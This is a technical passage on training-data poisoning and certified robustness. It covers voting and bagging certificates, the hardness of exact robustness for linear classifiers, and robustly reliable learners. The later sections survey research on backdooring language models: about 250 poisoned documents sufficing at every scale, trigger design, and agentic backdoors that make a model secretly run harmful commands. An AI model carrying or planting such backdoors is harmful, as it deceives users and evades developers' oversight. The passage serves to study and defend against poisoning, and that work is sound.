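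The formula also shows why a learner has to become more reliable as its training set grows if it is to tolerate the same share of poison. If it still fails 1% of the time with 100 million examples, an attacker can defeat it by replacing about 15,000 of them, or 0.015% of the data, compared with 0.15% for a million examples. In the coin example, the majority vote's failure probability shrinks exponentially as N grows, so the tolerable share stays at 1%.

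### What to measure instead of n

The conjecture's lower limit still holds, because the certificate for partition and vote doesn't rely on the conjecture. The upper limit still holds where a few rare examples provide nearly all the evidence, as in the matching, memorisation and threshold tasks.

Learners such as the majority and the median treat the labels fairly and get their answers from the data, which is what plausibility was supposed to require. This is a reason not to exclude them from the plausible learners just to save the general upper limit (own argument).

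A corrected version would replace 1/n with δ, the distance from the true distribution to the nearest allowed one with a different answer for x₀. With enough data and unlimited computing time, as robust statistics showed, the lethal dose is between δN/2 and δN replacements. The tasks with two labels fit this range (own calculations):

| Task | n | 1/n | δ | Share of replacements that defeats every plausible learner |
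|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, 1,000 inputs | 1,609 | 0.06% | 0.1% | about 0.05% |
| Coin, 51% | 4,100 | 0.024% | 1% | about 1% |
| Gaussian classes, gap 0.01 | 65,700 | 0.0015% | 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| Parity, 100 bits | 102 | 1% | 50% | about 25% |
| Flat boundary, 10,000 dimensions | order of 10,000 | about 0.01% | 0.32% | about 0.32% |

The limit is close to δ/2 in the memorisation and parity tasks, where the nearest alternative is a clearly different rule. There, the attacker only has to make the data fit both rules equally well. In the other three tasks, the alternatives form a continuum that includes exact ties, and the attacker has to move the data to a tie, which takes an amount δ of poison (own argument).

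Wang and colleagues' first theorem implies that n is at least of order 1/δ, but n can be much larger. In the coin and Gaussian tasks, the learner needs extra examples to average out random variation. In the parity task, it needs them to rule out a huge number of alternatives, each very different from the truth. Neither reason for a larger n helps the attacker once N is large. The limit of order N/√n for choosing between two known distributions can't replace the conjectured limit in general either. With 10,000 bits, N/√n is 1% of the data, while the parity learner tolerates almost 25% poison if N is large enough (own calculation).

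For noise-free labels, Balcan and colleagues' theorem is essentially the corrected version. It requires a training set of size on the order of d/s², where s is the most that the distance between two classifiers, measured on the training set, may differ from their true distance. It also assumes that the learner knows which class contains the true rule, and δ depends on that class. A larger class may contain an alternative closer to the true rule, which would lower the limit.

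This makes δ harder to estimate than n. A defender can at least bound n from a network's learning curve, but estimating δ for a photograph would require a list of all the ways photographs might plausibly have been labeled differently, and no such list exists.

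## What can be certified for a single prediction

Even when the lethal dose cannot be determined, as with photographs, a developer can still prove something about a single prediction. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and its developers call the refusal "provably robust to 100 poisoned examples". They may mean that the refusal is stable, meaning that no attacker who replaces 100 training examples could change it. This can be true even if nobody can prove it. They may mean that they have computed a proof of stability. Or they may mean that refusal is the right answer as long as at most 100 examples are poisoned. This last claim, correctness, is much stronger than stability, because even a useless model can be perfectly stable.

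### The optimal certificate

The optimal certificate of Hanneke and colleagues measures stability exactly. It is k/N, where k is the largest number of replacements that cannot change the learner's answer on x.

For a very simple learner, such as one that predicts the most common label among the copies of x, we can find k by counting. Counting doesn't work for a neural network, and there are far too many possible attacks to try them all. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, an attacker can flip nine labels in about 2 × 10⁴⁵ ways. An attacker who replaces just one image can choose from about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images (own calculations).

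Practical methods therefore prove a lower bound on k. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) call a method sound if every prediction it certifies as safe is safe, and complete if it certifies every safe prediction. Certification methods are usually sound but incomplete.

The vote count in partition and vote gives a sound certificate. With fixed blocks, k replacements reduce the winner's lead by at most 2k votes, whatever the attacker inserts. If the lead is larger than 2k, the same label wins on every training set within k replacements, as the optimal certificate requires.

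These bounds can be large enough to be useful. When Stable Partition and Vote learns a threshold rule from a million clean examples with 7,000 models, on average at least 98% of inputs get the right label and a certificate that holds against at least 1,000 replaced training examples (own calculation).

### How loose a vote count can be

Suppose a training set has 15 examples, all copies of x labeled "yes", split into five blocks of three. The base learner predicts the most common label in its block, so all five models vote "yes". This five-vote lead certifies the prediction against two replacements.

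But two "yes" labels in a block outvote a single "no". To change the prediction, the attacker has to relabel two examples in each of three blocks, or six in total, so the prediction is in fact stable against five replacements. A learner that took a majority vote over all 15 labels would withstand seven. With 101 examples in each block, the attacker would need 3 × 51 = 153 replacements, but the vote count would still certify stability against only two (own example).

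The vote count is this loose because it treats a model as compromised as soon as one example in its block changes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' certificates for label flips avoid this weakness.

### The best possible certificate for bagging

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves a result that seems to contradict this. It studies bagging, in which each model trains on b examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed. Let p₁ be the probability that such a model votes for the winning label and p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up.

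If an attacker replaces r of the N training examples, a random sample contains none of the replaced ones with probability (1 − r/N)^b. Models trained on those samples vote as before. In the worst case, all the others switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe as long as

2 · (1 − (1 − r/N)^b) < p₁ − p₂.

With N = 50,000, b = 100 and a lead of 60 percentage points, the certificate covers up to 178 replacements. Jia and colleagues also give formulas for weaker attackers. In the same example, the prediction is safe against up to 235 insertions or 456 deletions (own calculations). Deletions do the least damage because they remove samples that favoured the winner without letting the attacker create new samples.

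Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and estimated p₁ and p₂ cautiously enough that all the certificates for 10,000 test images hold at once with 99.9% confidence. At that confidence, even if all 1,000 models agree, the lower bound on p₁ is only 98.2% (own calculation). On MNIST, with 100 examples per model, they certified 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned training examples. Each certificate covers the worst case for one image, in which the attacker uses every poisoned example to change that image's prediction. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead bounds how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change.

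Jia and colleagues then prove that nobody can certify more replacements if they make no assumptions about the base learner. For any larger number, there is a base learner with the same vote shares and a poisoned training set that produces a different winner or a tie. (Apart from rounding, the theorem requires that p₁ and p₂ add up to no more than 1, and that the other labels can share the remaining votes without any of them overtaking the runner-up.)

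The proof uses a strange base learner that votes for the winner whenever its sample contains a genuine example the attacker will replace, and for the runner-up whenever its sample contains a poisoned one. Each replacement therefore does as much damage as possible. No sensible training method behaves like this, but a certificate based only on vote shares has to cover it, because its votes on the original data would look the same as an ordinary learner's.

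A certificate based only on the votes can greatly understate how stable a prediction is. Suppose all 50,000 training examples are copies of x labelled "yes", and each model takes the majority label of 101 random examples. All the models vote "yes", and the certificate covers 341 replacements. But an attacker would have to relabel 25,000 examples before "no" ties with "yes", so the prediction is stable against 24,999 (own calculation). The theorem still holds, because some other base learner with unanimous votes would fail after 342 replacements. It limits what anyone can prove from the votes alone, but not how stable bagging is with a particular base learner or how much poison the task tolerates, so it doesn't show that voting is the best possible defence.

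A better certificate has to use information about how the base learner trains. Sosnin and colleagues do this for a single model trained by gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. Throughout training, their method tracks a range that contains every value the parameters could reach under any permitted poisoning. It certifies the prediction if all the models in the final range give x the same label. The range may also include models that no attack can produce, so the method can fail to certify a stable prediction.

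Sosnin and colleagues say their method complements voting. If it could show that every model in a vote withstands one bad example in its block, an attacker would need two bad examples to change each vote. The median certificate for DPA on CIFAR-10 would then rise from nine changes to 19 (own calculation).

### Exact robustness is hard to compute even for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers and an attacker who can only flip labels, we might hope to compute exactly how many flips it takes to change a prediction. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the robustness r of a training set as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input the label the attacker wants. A classifier fits the flipped labels when the attacker has flipped exactly the examples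 it got wrong, so r is also the smallest number of mistakes a linear classifier can make on the original labels while giving the test input the attacker's label.

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly and most researchers believe that none exists. The proof turns the NP-complete problem of finding a network's smallest vertex cover into training data. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. The training data has a "no" example for each node and a "yes" example for each link. The features are chosen so that, to get the answer "no" on the test input, the attacker has to flip the label of every link or of at least one of its ends. The smallest number of flips then equals the size of the smallest cover, which is two for a triangle.

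The printed construction does not account for the constant term that a linear classifier may add to its score. For the triangle, a classifier with all weights equal to 9 and a constant of −10 gives the attacker's answer without any flips. The theorem still holds, because the construction can be repaired by adding enough "yes" examples with all features at zero, which forces the constant to be non-negative (own check).

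The theorem concerns the hardest training sets, which must have many features. With a single feature, a classifier is a cut-off and a direction, so a computer can try every cut-off between neighbouring examples (own argument).

For larger problems, Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on r. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum number of mistakes in each part, and add up these minimums. The sum can't exceed r, because the best classifier for the whole set makes at least the minimum number of mistakes in every part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, train an ordinary linear classifier, and count its mistakes on the original data.

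The two bounds are usually far apart. These are averages over the test inputs for four of their fifteen datasets:

| Data | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38.2 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

On all fifteen datasets, the average upper bound is at least 3.8 times the average lower bound (own calculation). The lower bound is weak because it allows a different classifier for each part. Still, in the census data it exceeds 500 flips for 5% of test inputs, although the median is zero.

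The upper bound can be very low. For one handwritten 0, flipping two training labels is enough for some linear classifier to fit the data and classify the digit as a 4. A model actually trained on those labels may not make that error. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels that gave their upper bound and trained a new classifier, the test input got the attacker's label only 17% of the time on the digits and 33% on the census data, but at least 97% on several text datasets. Several classifiers may fit the poisoned data about equally well, and r doesn't determine which one training will produce.

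### Certifying that the answer is right

The same number r can also certify that an answer is correct. If the true rule is a linear classifier and an attacker has corrupted k examples, the true rule makes at most k mistakes on the resulting data. So if every linear classifier that answers "no" makes more than k mistakes, the right answer must be "yes".

Balcan and colleagues build their robustly reliable learners on this argument. Such a learner returns a label and a share η, and guarantees that the label is correct if at most that share of the training data is corrupt and the true rule belongs to a known class. To choose the label and η, it considers every classifier in the class that makes at most ηN mistakes on the N training examples. If the attacker has corrupted at most ηN examples, the true rule is one of these classifiers, so when they all agree on x, their shared label is correct.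 The inputs on which they agree form the agreement region.

For example, take 20 training inputs at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, labelled "no" up to 10 and "yes" from 11. The class consists of thresholds that answer "yes" above a certain point (own example):

| Input | Fewest mistakes if the answer is "yes" | Fewest mistakes if the answer is "no" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0 | 0 | no answer |
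| 11.5 | 0 | 1 | "yes", if no example is corrupt |
| 12.5 | 0 | 2 | "yes", if at most 1 is corrupt |
| 14.5 | 0 | 4 | "yes", if at most 3 are corrupt |
| 19.5 | 0 | 9 | "yes", if at most 8 are corrupt |

A threshold that gives "no" on 14.5 must be above 14.5, so it misclassifies the four examples at 11, 12, 13 and 14. If at most three examples are corrupt, no such threshold can be the true rule.

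An attacker can still stop the learner from answering. If he relabels 13 and 14 as "no", the best threshold that gives each answer on 14.5 makes two mistakes, so the learner abstains. But he can't get a wrong answer certified against as many corruptions as he has made, because the true rule makes at most that many mistakes on the corrupted data.

Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can certify more, and the example shows why. After the attacker relabels 13 and 14, the data are two replacements away from both the original set and a clean set in which the threshold lies just below 15. In that second set, 11 to 14 are all "no", and so is the right answer on 14.5. A learner that certified either answer against two corruptions would be wrong in one of these two cases. The input 14.5 therefore stays certified against one corruption whatever an attacker with that budget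 does, but no learner can guarantee this for two. Among learners that guarantee correctness for every rule in the class, the same learner is the best possible for every input and every budget. Someone who always needs an answer could guess at a tie and be right half the time.

A defender sees only data that may already be poisoned, but can still check a sufficient condition. If all classifiers with at most 3k mistakes on those data agree on x, an attacker with k replacements couldn't have prevented the learner from certifying x against k corruptions. On the 20 clean examples, all thresholds with at most three mistakes classify 14.5 as "yes", which confirms that k = 1 is safe.

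To compute the certificate, Balcan and colleagues assume a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on any dataset. They run it once for each possible label of x, after adding N + 1 copies of x with that label. A classifier that gave x a different label would make at least N + 1 mistakes, more than any classifier can make on the N original examples, so the procedure always returns a classifier that gives x the added label. Gupta and colleagues add copies of the test input for the same reason, but ordinary training doesn't reliably find the classifier with the fewest mistakes, so they obtain only an upper bound. Their NP-completeness result makes a fast exact procedure for all linear problems unlikely (own argument). Balcan and colleagues' fast method for linear separators avoids this difficulty by assuming a well-behaved input distribution.

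The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the class. If the right answer were "no" between 14.2 and 14.8 and "yes" on both sides, no training example would reveal it, and the learner would wrongly certify "yes" on 14.5. Balcan and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for when no classifier in the class is perfect. The learner can then be wrong, but only on inputs that every low-error classifier in the class also gets wrong.

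### Classes that can fit anything

A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the classifiers in it that fit the training data perfectly agree on fewer inputs. If two of them disagree on x, a robustly reliable learner has to abstain. Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so a learner for that class would abstain on nearly every new input.

*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this by measuring how complex each classifier is. It assumes the attacker can only add examples. Given an input and a budget of b corrupt examples, the learner returns a label and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Some classifier of complexity c_low gives that label and makes at most b mistakes on the training data. Every classifier that gives a different label and makes at most b mistakes on that data has complexity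 at least c_high. The label is therefore correct if at most b examples are corrupt and the true rule is less complex than c_high. The learner abstains if c_high is no greater than c_low.

On a line, complexity can be the number of switches between "no" and "yes". In the example with 20 inputs, suppose that any pattern of switches is now allowed. A classifier with one switch can fit the data and answer "yes" at 14.5. To answer "no" there with at most three mistakes, a classifier needs three switches, because it has to change to "no" just around 14.5 and then back. For budgets of up to three, the learner therefore returns "yes" with levels 1 and 3, and the answer is right if the true rule has fewer than three switches. The exception between 14.2 and 14.8 has exactly three, so the guarantee does not cover it. With a budget of four, a classifier can also answer "no" at 14.5 with a single switch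 above that point, so the learner abstains (own calculation).

Complexity may also depend on the input. One of Blum and Saless's measures is 1 divided by the distance from x to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. Since 14 and 15 are both "yes", a classifier that fits the data but answers "no" on 14.5 has to change its answer within 0.5 on either side. The learner's "yes" on 14.5 is therefore right if the data are clean and the true boundary is more than 0.5 away. With two corrupt examples, 14 and 15 might both be wrong, so the boundary has to be more than 1.5 away to guarantee the answer (own calculation). This method works even if the class contains every possible function.

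Blum and Saless prove that, as with the original version, no learner with the same kind of guarantee can certify more inputs, whatever level of complexity the user accepts. Their general method must solve a new optimisation problem for each test input, which can take as long as retraining. For some simple classes and complexity measures, they give algorithms that update an earlier solution and answer much faster.

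Users still have to decide how complex the true rule might be, but they can decide this separately for each prediction. For photographs, the distance-based version would need a similarity measure under which images with different correct labels are never close together (own argument). Raw pixel distance doesn't meet this requirement, and if developers learn a better measure from data, an attacker may be able to poison that data too.

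## Rare inputs, backdoor triggers and growing training sets

Under the lethal dose conjecture, an input that needs 1,000 clean examples tolerates about 1,000 poisoned ones out of a million and about 1,000,000 out of a billion, so the number grows with the training set while the share stays at 0.1%. The corrected limit of order δN also grows in proportion to N, because δ doesn't depend on N. An attacker who can plant only a fixed number of examples should therefore become less dangerous as developers train on more data, but a large experiment on language models in October 2025 found no such effect.

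### Inputs of unequal frequency

In Wang and colleagues' memorisation task, all inputs are equally common. Suppose instead that an input x₀ makes up a share p of the examples, and that the other inputs still give no information about its label. The earlier argument still holds with p in place of 1/m (own calculations throughout this subsection). With ten labels, n is about 2.2/p, and the lethal dose is the number of copies of x₀ in the training set, about pN.

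For p = 1/1,000, a training set of a million examples contains 1,000 copies on average, and one of a billion contains a million. For p = 1/N, the training set contains one copy on average, however large it is. About 37% of training sets contain none, so even without poison a learner is right only 67% of the time. Another 37% contain exactly one copy, which an adversary can remove with a single deletion. Here n is about 2.2N, more than the whole training set, so N/n is below one.

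A larger dataset makes some rare inputs safer. An input with p = 1/1,000,000 has about one copy in a million examples but 1,000 in a billion. How much this helps overall depends on how many rare inputs there are. Suppose there are a million distinct inputs whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. An attacker picks one test input and inserts 250 copies of it with a wrong label. This at least ties the vote if the dataset has 250 or fewer genuine copies.

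| Training examples | Inputs with more than 250 genuine copies | Share of test inputs that 250 insertions can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 280 | 57% |
| 100,000,000 | about 28,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 280,000 | 9% |

If larger datasets also bring in new rare inputs, the last column falls more slowly.

### Inputs that clean data never cover

A secret trigger is the extreme case, because p is zero. If a learner treats a photograph with the trigger as unrelated to all other photographs, clean data contain no information about its label. A single poisoned example can then determine the prediction, so the lethal dose is about one, whatever N is.

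Most learners generalise from similar inputs. A photograph of a cat with a small patch in the corner looks much like other photographs of cats, and a model that has never seen the patch will usually still label it "cat". Poisoned examples can change this by teaching the model that the patch means "dog". The rules "ignore the patch" and "the patch means dog" make identical predictions on clean data, so no amount of clean data can distinguish them. Suppose the learner initially assigns the first rule a probability a billion times higher than the second, and assumes that one label in a thousand is wrong. Each patched cat labelled "dog" then shifts the odds by a factor of about 1,000, so three of them make the two rules about equally likely, whether the training set size N is a thousand or a billion (own example).

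If the task allows both rules, the distance δ to the nearest alternative with a different answer is zero. A defender can raise the lethal dose only by ruling out the second rule in advance, for example by ignoring rare patterns, as Stable Partition and Vote does. The tolerable number of triggered examples then grows with N (own argument).

### Which triggers succeed

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) analyses triggers for learners that do generalise. In its model, the attacker shifts a share η of the training inputs by a fixed vector, the trigger, and gives them all the same label. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model's errors on clean inputs and on triggered inputs are both of the same order as a cleanly trained model's error on clean inputs.

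A backdoor's success depends on the share of poison, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. The two sets of labels interfere less when the triggered inputs overlap less with clean ones. If the clean inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, the best direction for the trigger is where the cloud is narrowest, but the square of the trigger's length must still grow in proportion to ln N. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, as with a corner pixel that is black in every clean image, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however faint.

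These results assume that η, the poisoned fraction of the training set, stays fixed as N grows, and they don't carry over to a fixed number of poisoned examples. The upper bound on the error for triggered inputs includes the term r/η, where r is the model's overall error on data drawn from the poisoned distribution. With k poisoned examples, η is k/N and the term becomes rN/k. This term shrinks only if r falls faster than 1/N, and the typical rates the paper cites are slower (own calculation).

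Wang, Xian and colleagues leave open the case where the share shrinks toward zero. They expect the answer to depend on both the data and the learner, and mention nearest-neighbour methods. Suppose a learner predicts the majority label among the 11 training examples closest to the input, and triggered inputs lie closer to one another than to any clean input. Six poisoned examples are enough for any training set size N. If the learner instead uses √N neighbours, the attacker needs about 500 poisoned examples for N = 1,000,000 and about 5,000 for N = 100,000,000 (own example). The choice of learner alone can therefore determine whether the required number stays constant as N grows.

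They also ran an experiment on handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 41% of the time when 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, 92% at 1% and 98% at 5%. The size of the training set stayed the same, so the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together, and the results can't show which of the two matters.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100,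 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents it worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a share that shrank as the models grew (the two middle rows are own calculations):

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
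|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

These runs show that the required number of poisoned documents does not grow in proportion to the data, but it could still grow slowly. It could have risen from just over 100 on the smallest dataset, of 6 billion tokens, to just under 250 on the largest, which would be growth of roughly N^(1/4) (own calculation). Most of the runs also used larger models for larger datasets. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison in more data.

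Their fine-tuning experiments, which continue the training of an existing model, avoid this problem. They kept the model fixed and increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. At every size, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger with a success rate above 80%. For a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted a formula in which the required number grows roughly as log log N. By that formula, a hundred times more data raises the number needed for 80% success only from about 30 to about 34 (own calculation). They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

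The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

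### Harder behaviours and other kinds of harm

Later fine-tuning work supports the emphasis on the number of poisoned examples, though the number needed was different. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor meant to make the model secretly misuse software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the earlier one.

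Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found poisoned examples that failed to install a backdoor by themselves but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone don't show which of their features should set off the bad behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger.

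*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the 2025 study was limited in scope, because producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, leaking a user's data, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset so that a model would later run a harmful command, and then trained the model further on clean data to act as an agent. They used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 2025 study's 250 documents contained (own calculation).

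The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of test prompts when the trigger was a rare string, and on 92.7% when it was ordinary text. The attack still sometimes succeeded when poison made up 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. Larger models were more vulnerable, but all the models trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack's success depends on the amount of poisoned data or on its share of the training set.

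We expect the poisoned share of the training data to matter when clean data already influence the behaviour, as in the memorisation task. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports attempts to shift a model's preference between two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference moved by 3 percentage points with 0.001% poison, 9.5 points with 0.01% and 18.6 points with 0.1%. Before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a given share had roughly the same effect across model sizes.

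General damage to a model also depends on the poisoned share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text, and found that this damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. If training responded smoothly to poison, the power would normally be two, because a share η would shift the model's parameters by an amount of order η, and near the best setting the error rises with the square of the shift. The measured powers were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the useful information.

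### A theory of the near-constant number

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mechanism for the 2025 finding. They study a single artificial neuron trained on two classes of data, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and ask how strong a trigger must be to work when a share η of the training data is poisoned. If the neuron can only weigh the features it was given, the required strength grows as η^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength grows only as η^(−1/4). When the poisoned share is a hundredth as large, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

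This reduces the extra trigger strength an attacker needs to offset dilution, but some is still needed. Between the 600-million and 13-billion-parameter models in the table, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22. Even with feature learning, the theory would require a trigger 2.2 times as strong (own calculation), yet the same trigger worked for both models. In the theory, the success rate at a fixed trigger strength falls to the clean model's ordinary error rate as the poisoned share approaches zero. One likely reason for the difference is that the theory's clean inputs also vary in the trigger's direction, so more clean data provide evidence against the trigger rule, whereas clean text practically never contains a secret phrase (own argument). Seddik and Seddik leave finite training sets to future work.

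### Why the finding doesn't settle the conjecture

The conjecture's limit applies to every plausible learner, but Souly and colleagues tested only ordinary training. A better defence might tolerate many more poisoned documents.

Partition and vote would be one such defence, but it would call for much smaller models. Suppose a developer splits the 260 billion tokens among 501 models, with each document going whole to a single model, and the models vote on every token. Where all 501 agree, 250 inserted documents can flip at most 250 votes, which reduces the lead by 500 and leaves the outcome unchanged. If each model's share stayed the same size, doubling the data would let the vote withstand about twice as many documents. But each model would see only about 520 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 26 million parameters, a five-hundredth of the original size (own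 calculation).

The value of n is also unclear for a prompt that contains the trigger. If the right response is ordinary text and the learner may assume that strange phrases don't matter, n is some fixed number. Under the conjecture, a defence such as the vote could then tolerate more poison as N grows, but the experiment didn't test such a defence. If the task instead allows a rule such as "write gibberish after this phrase", clean data can't rule it out, and the lethal dose is close to one at every N. With ordinary training, 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to implant the backdoor, so such training evidently starts with some bias towards ignoring the phrase, but about 250 were enough however much clean text the model was trained on (own argument).
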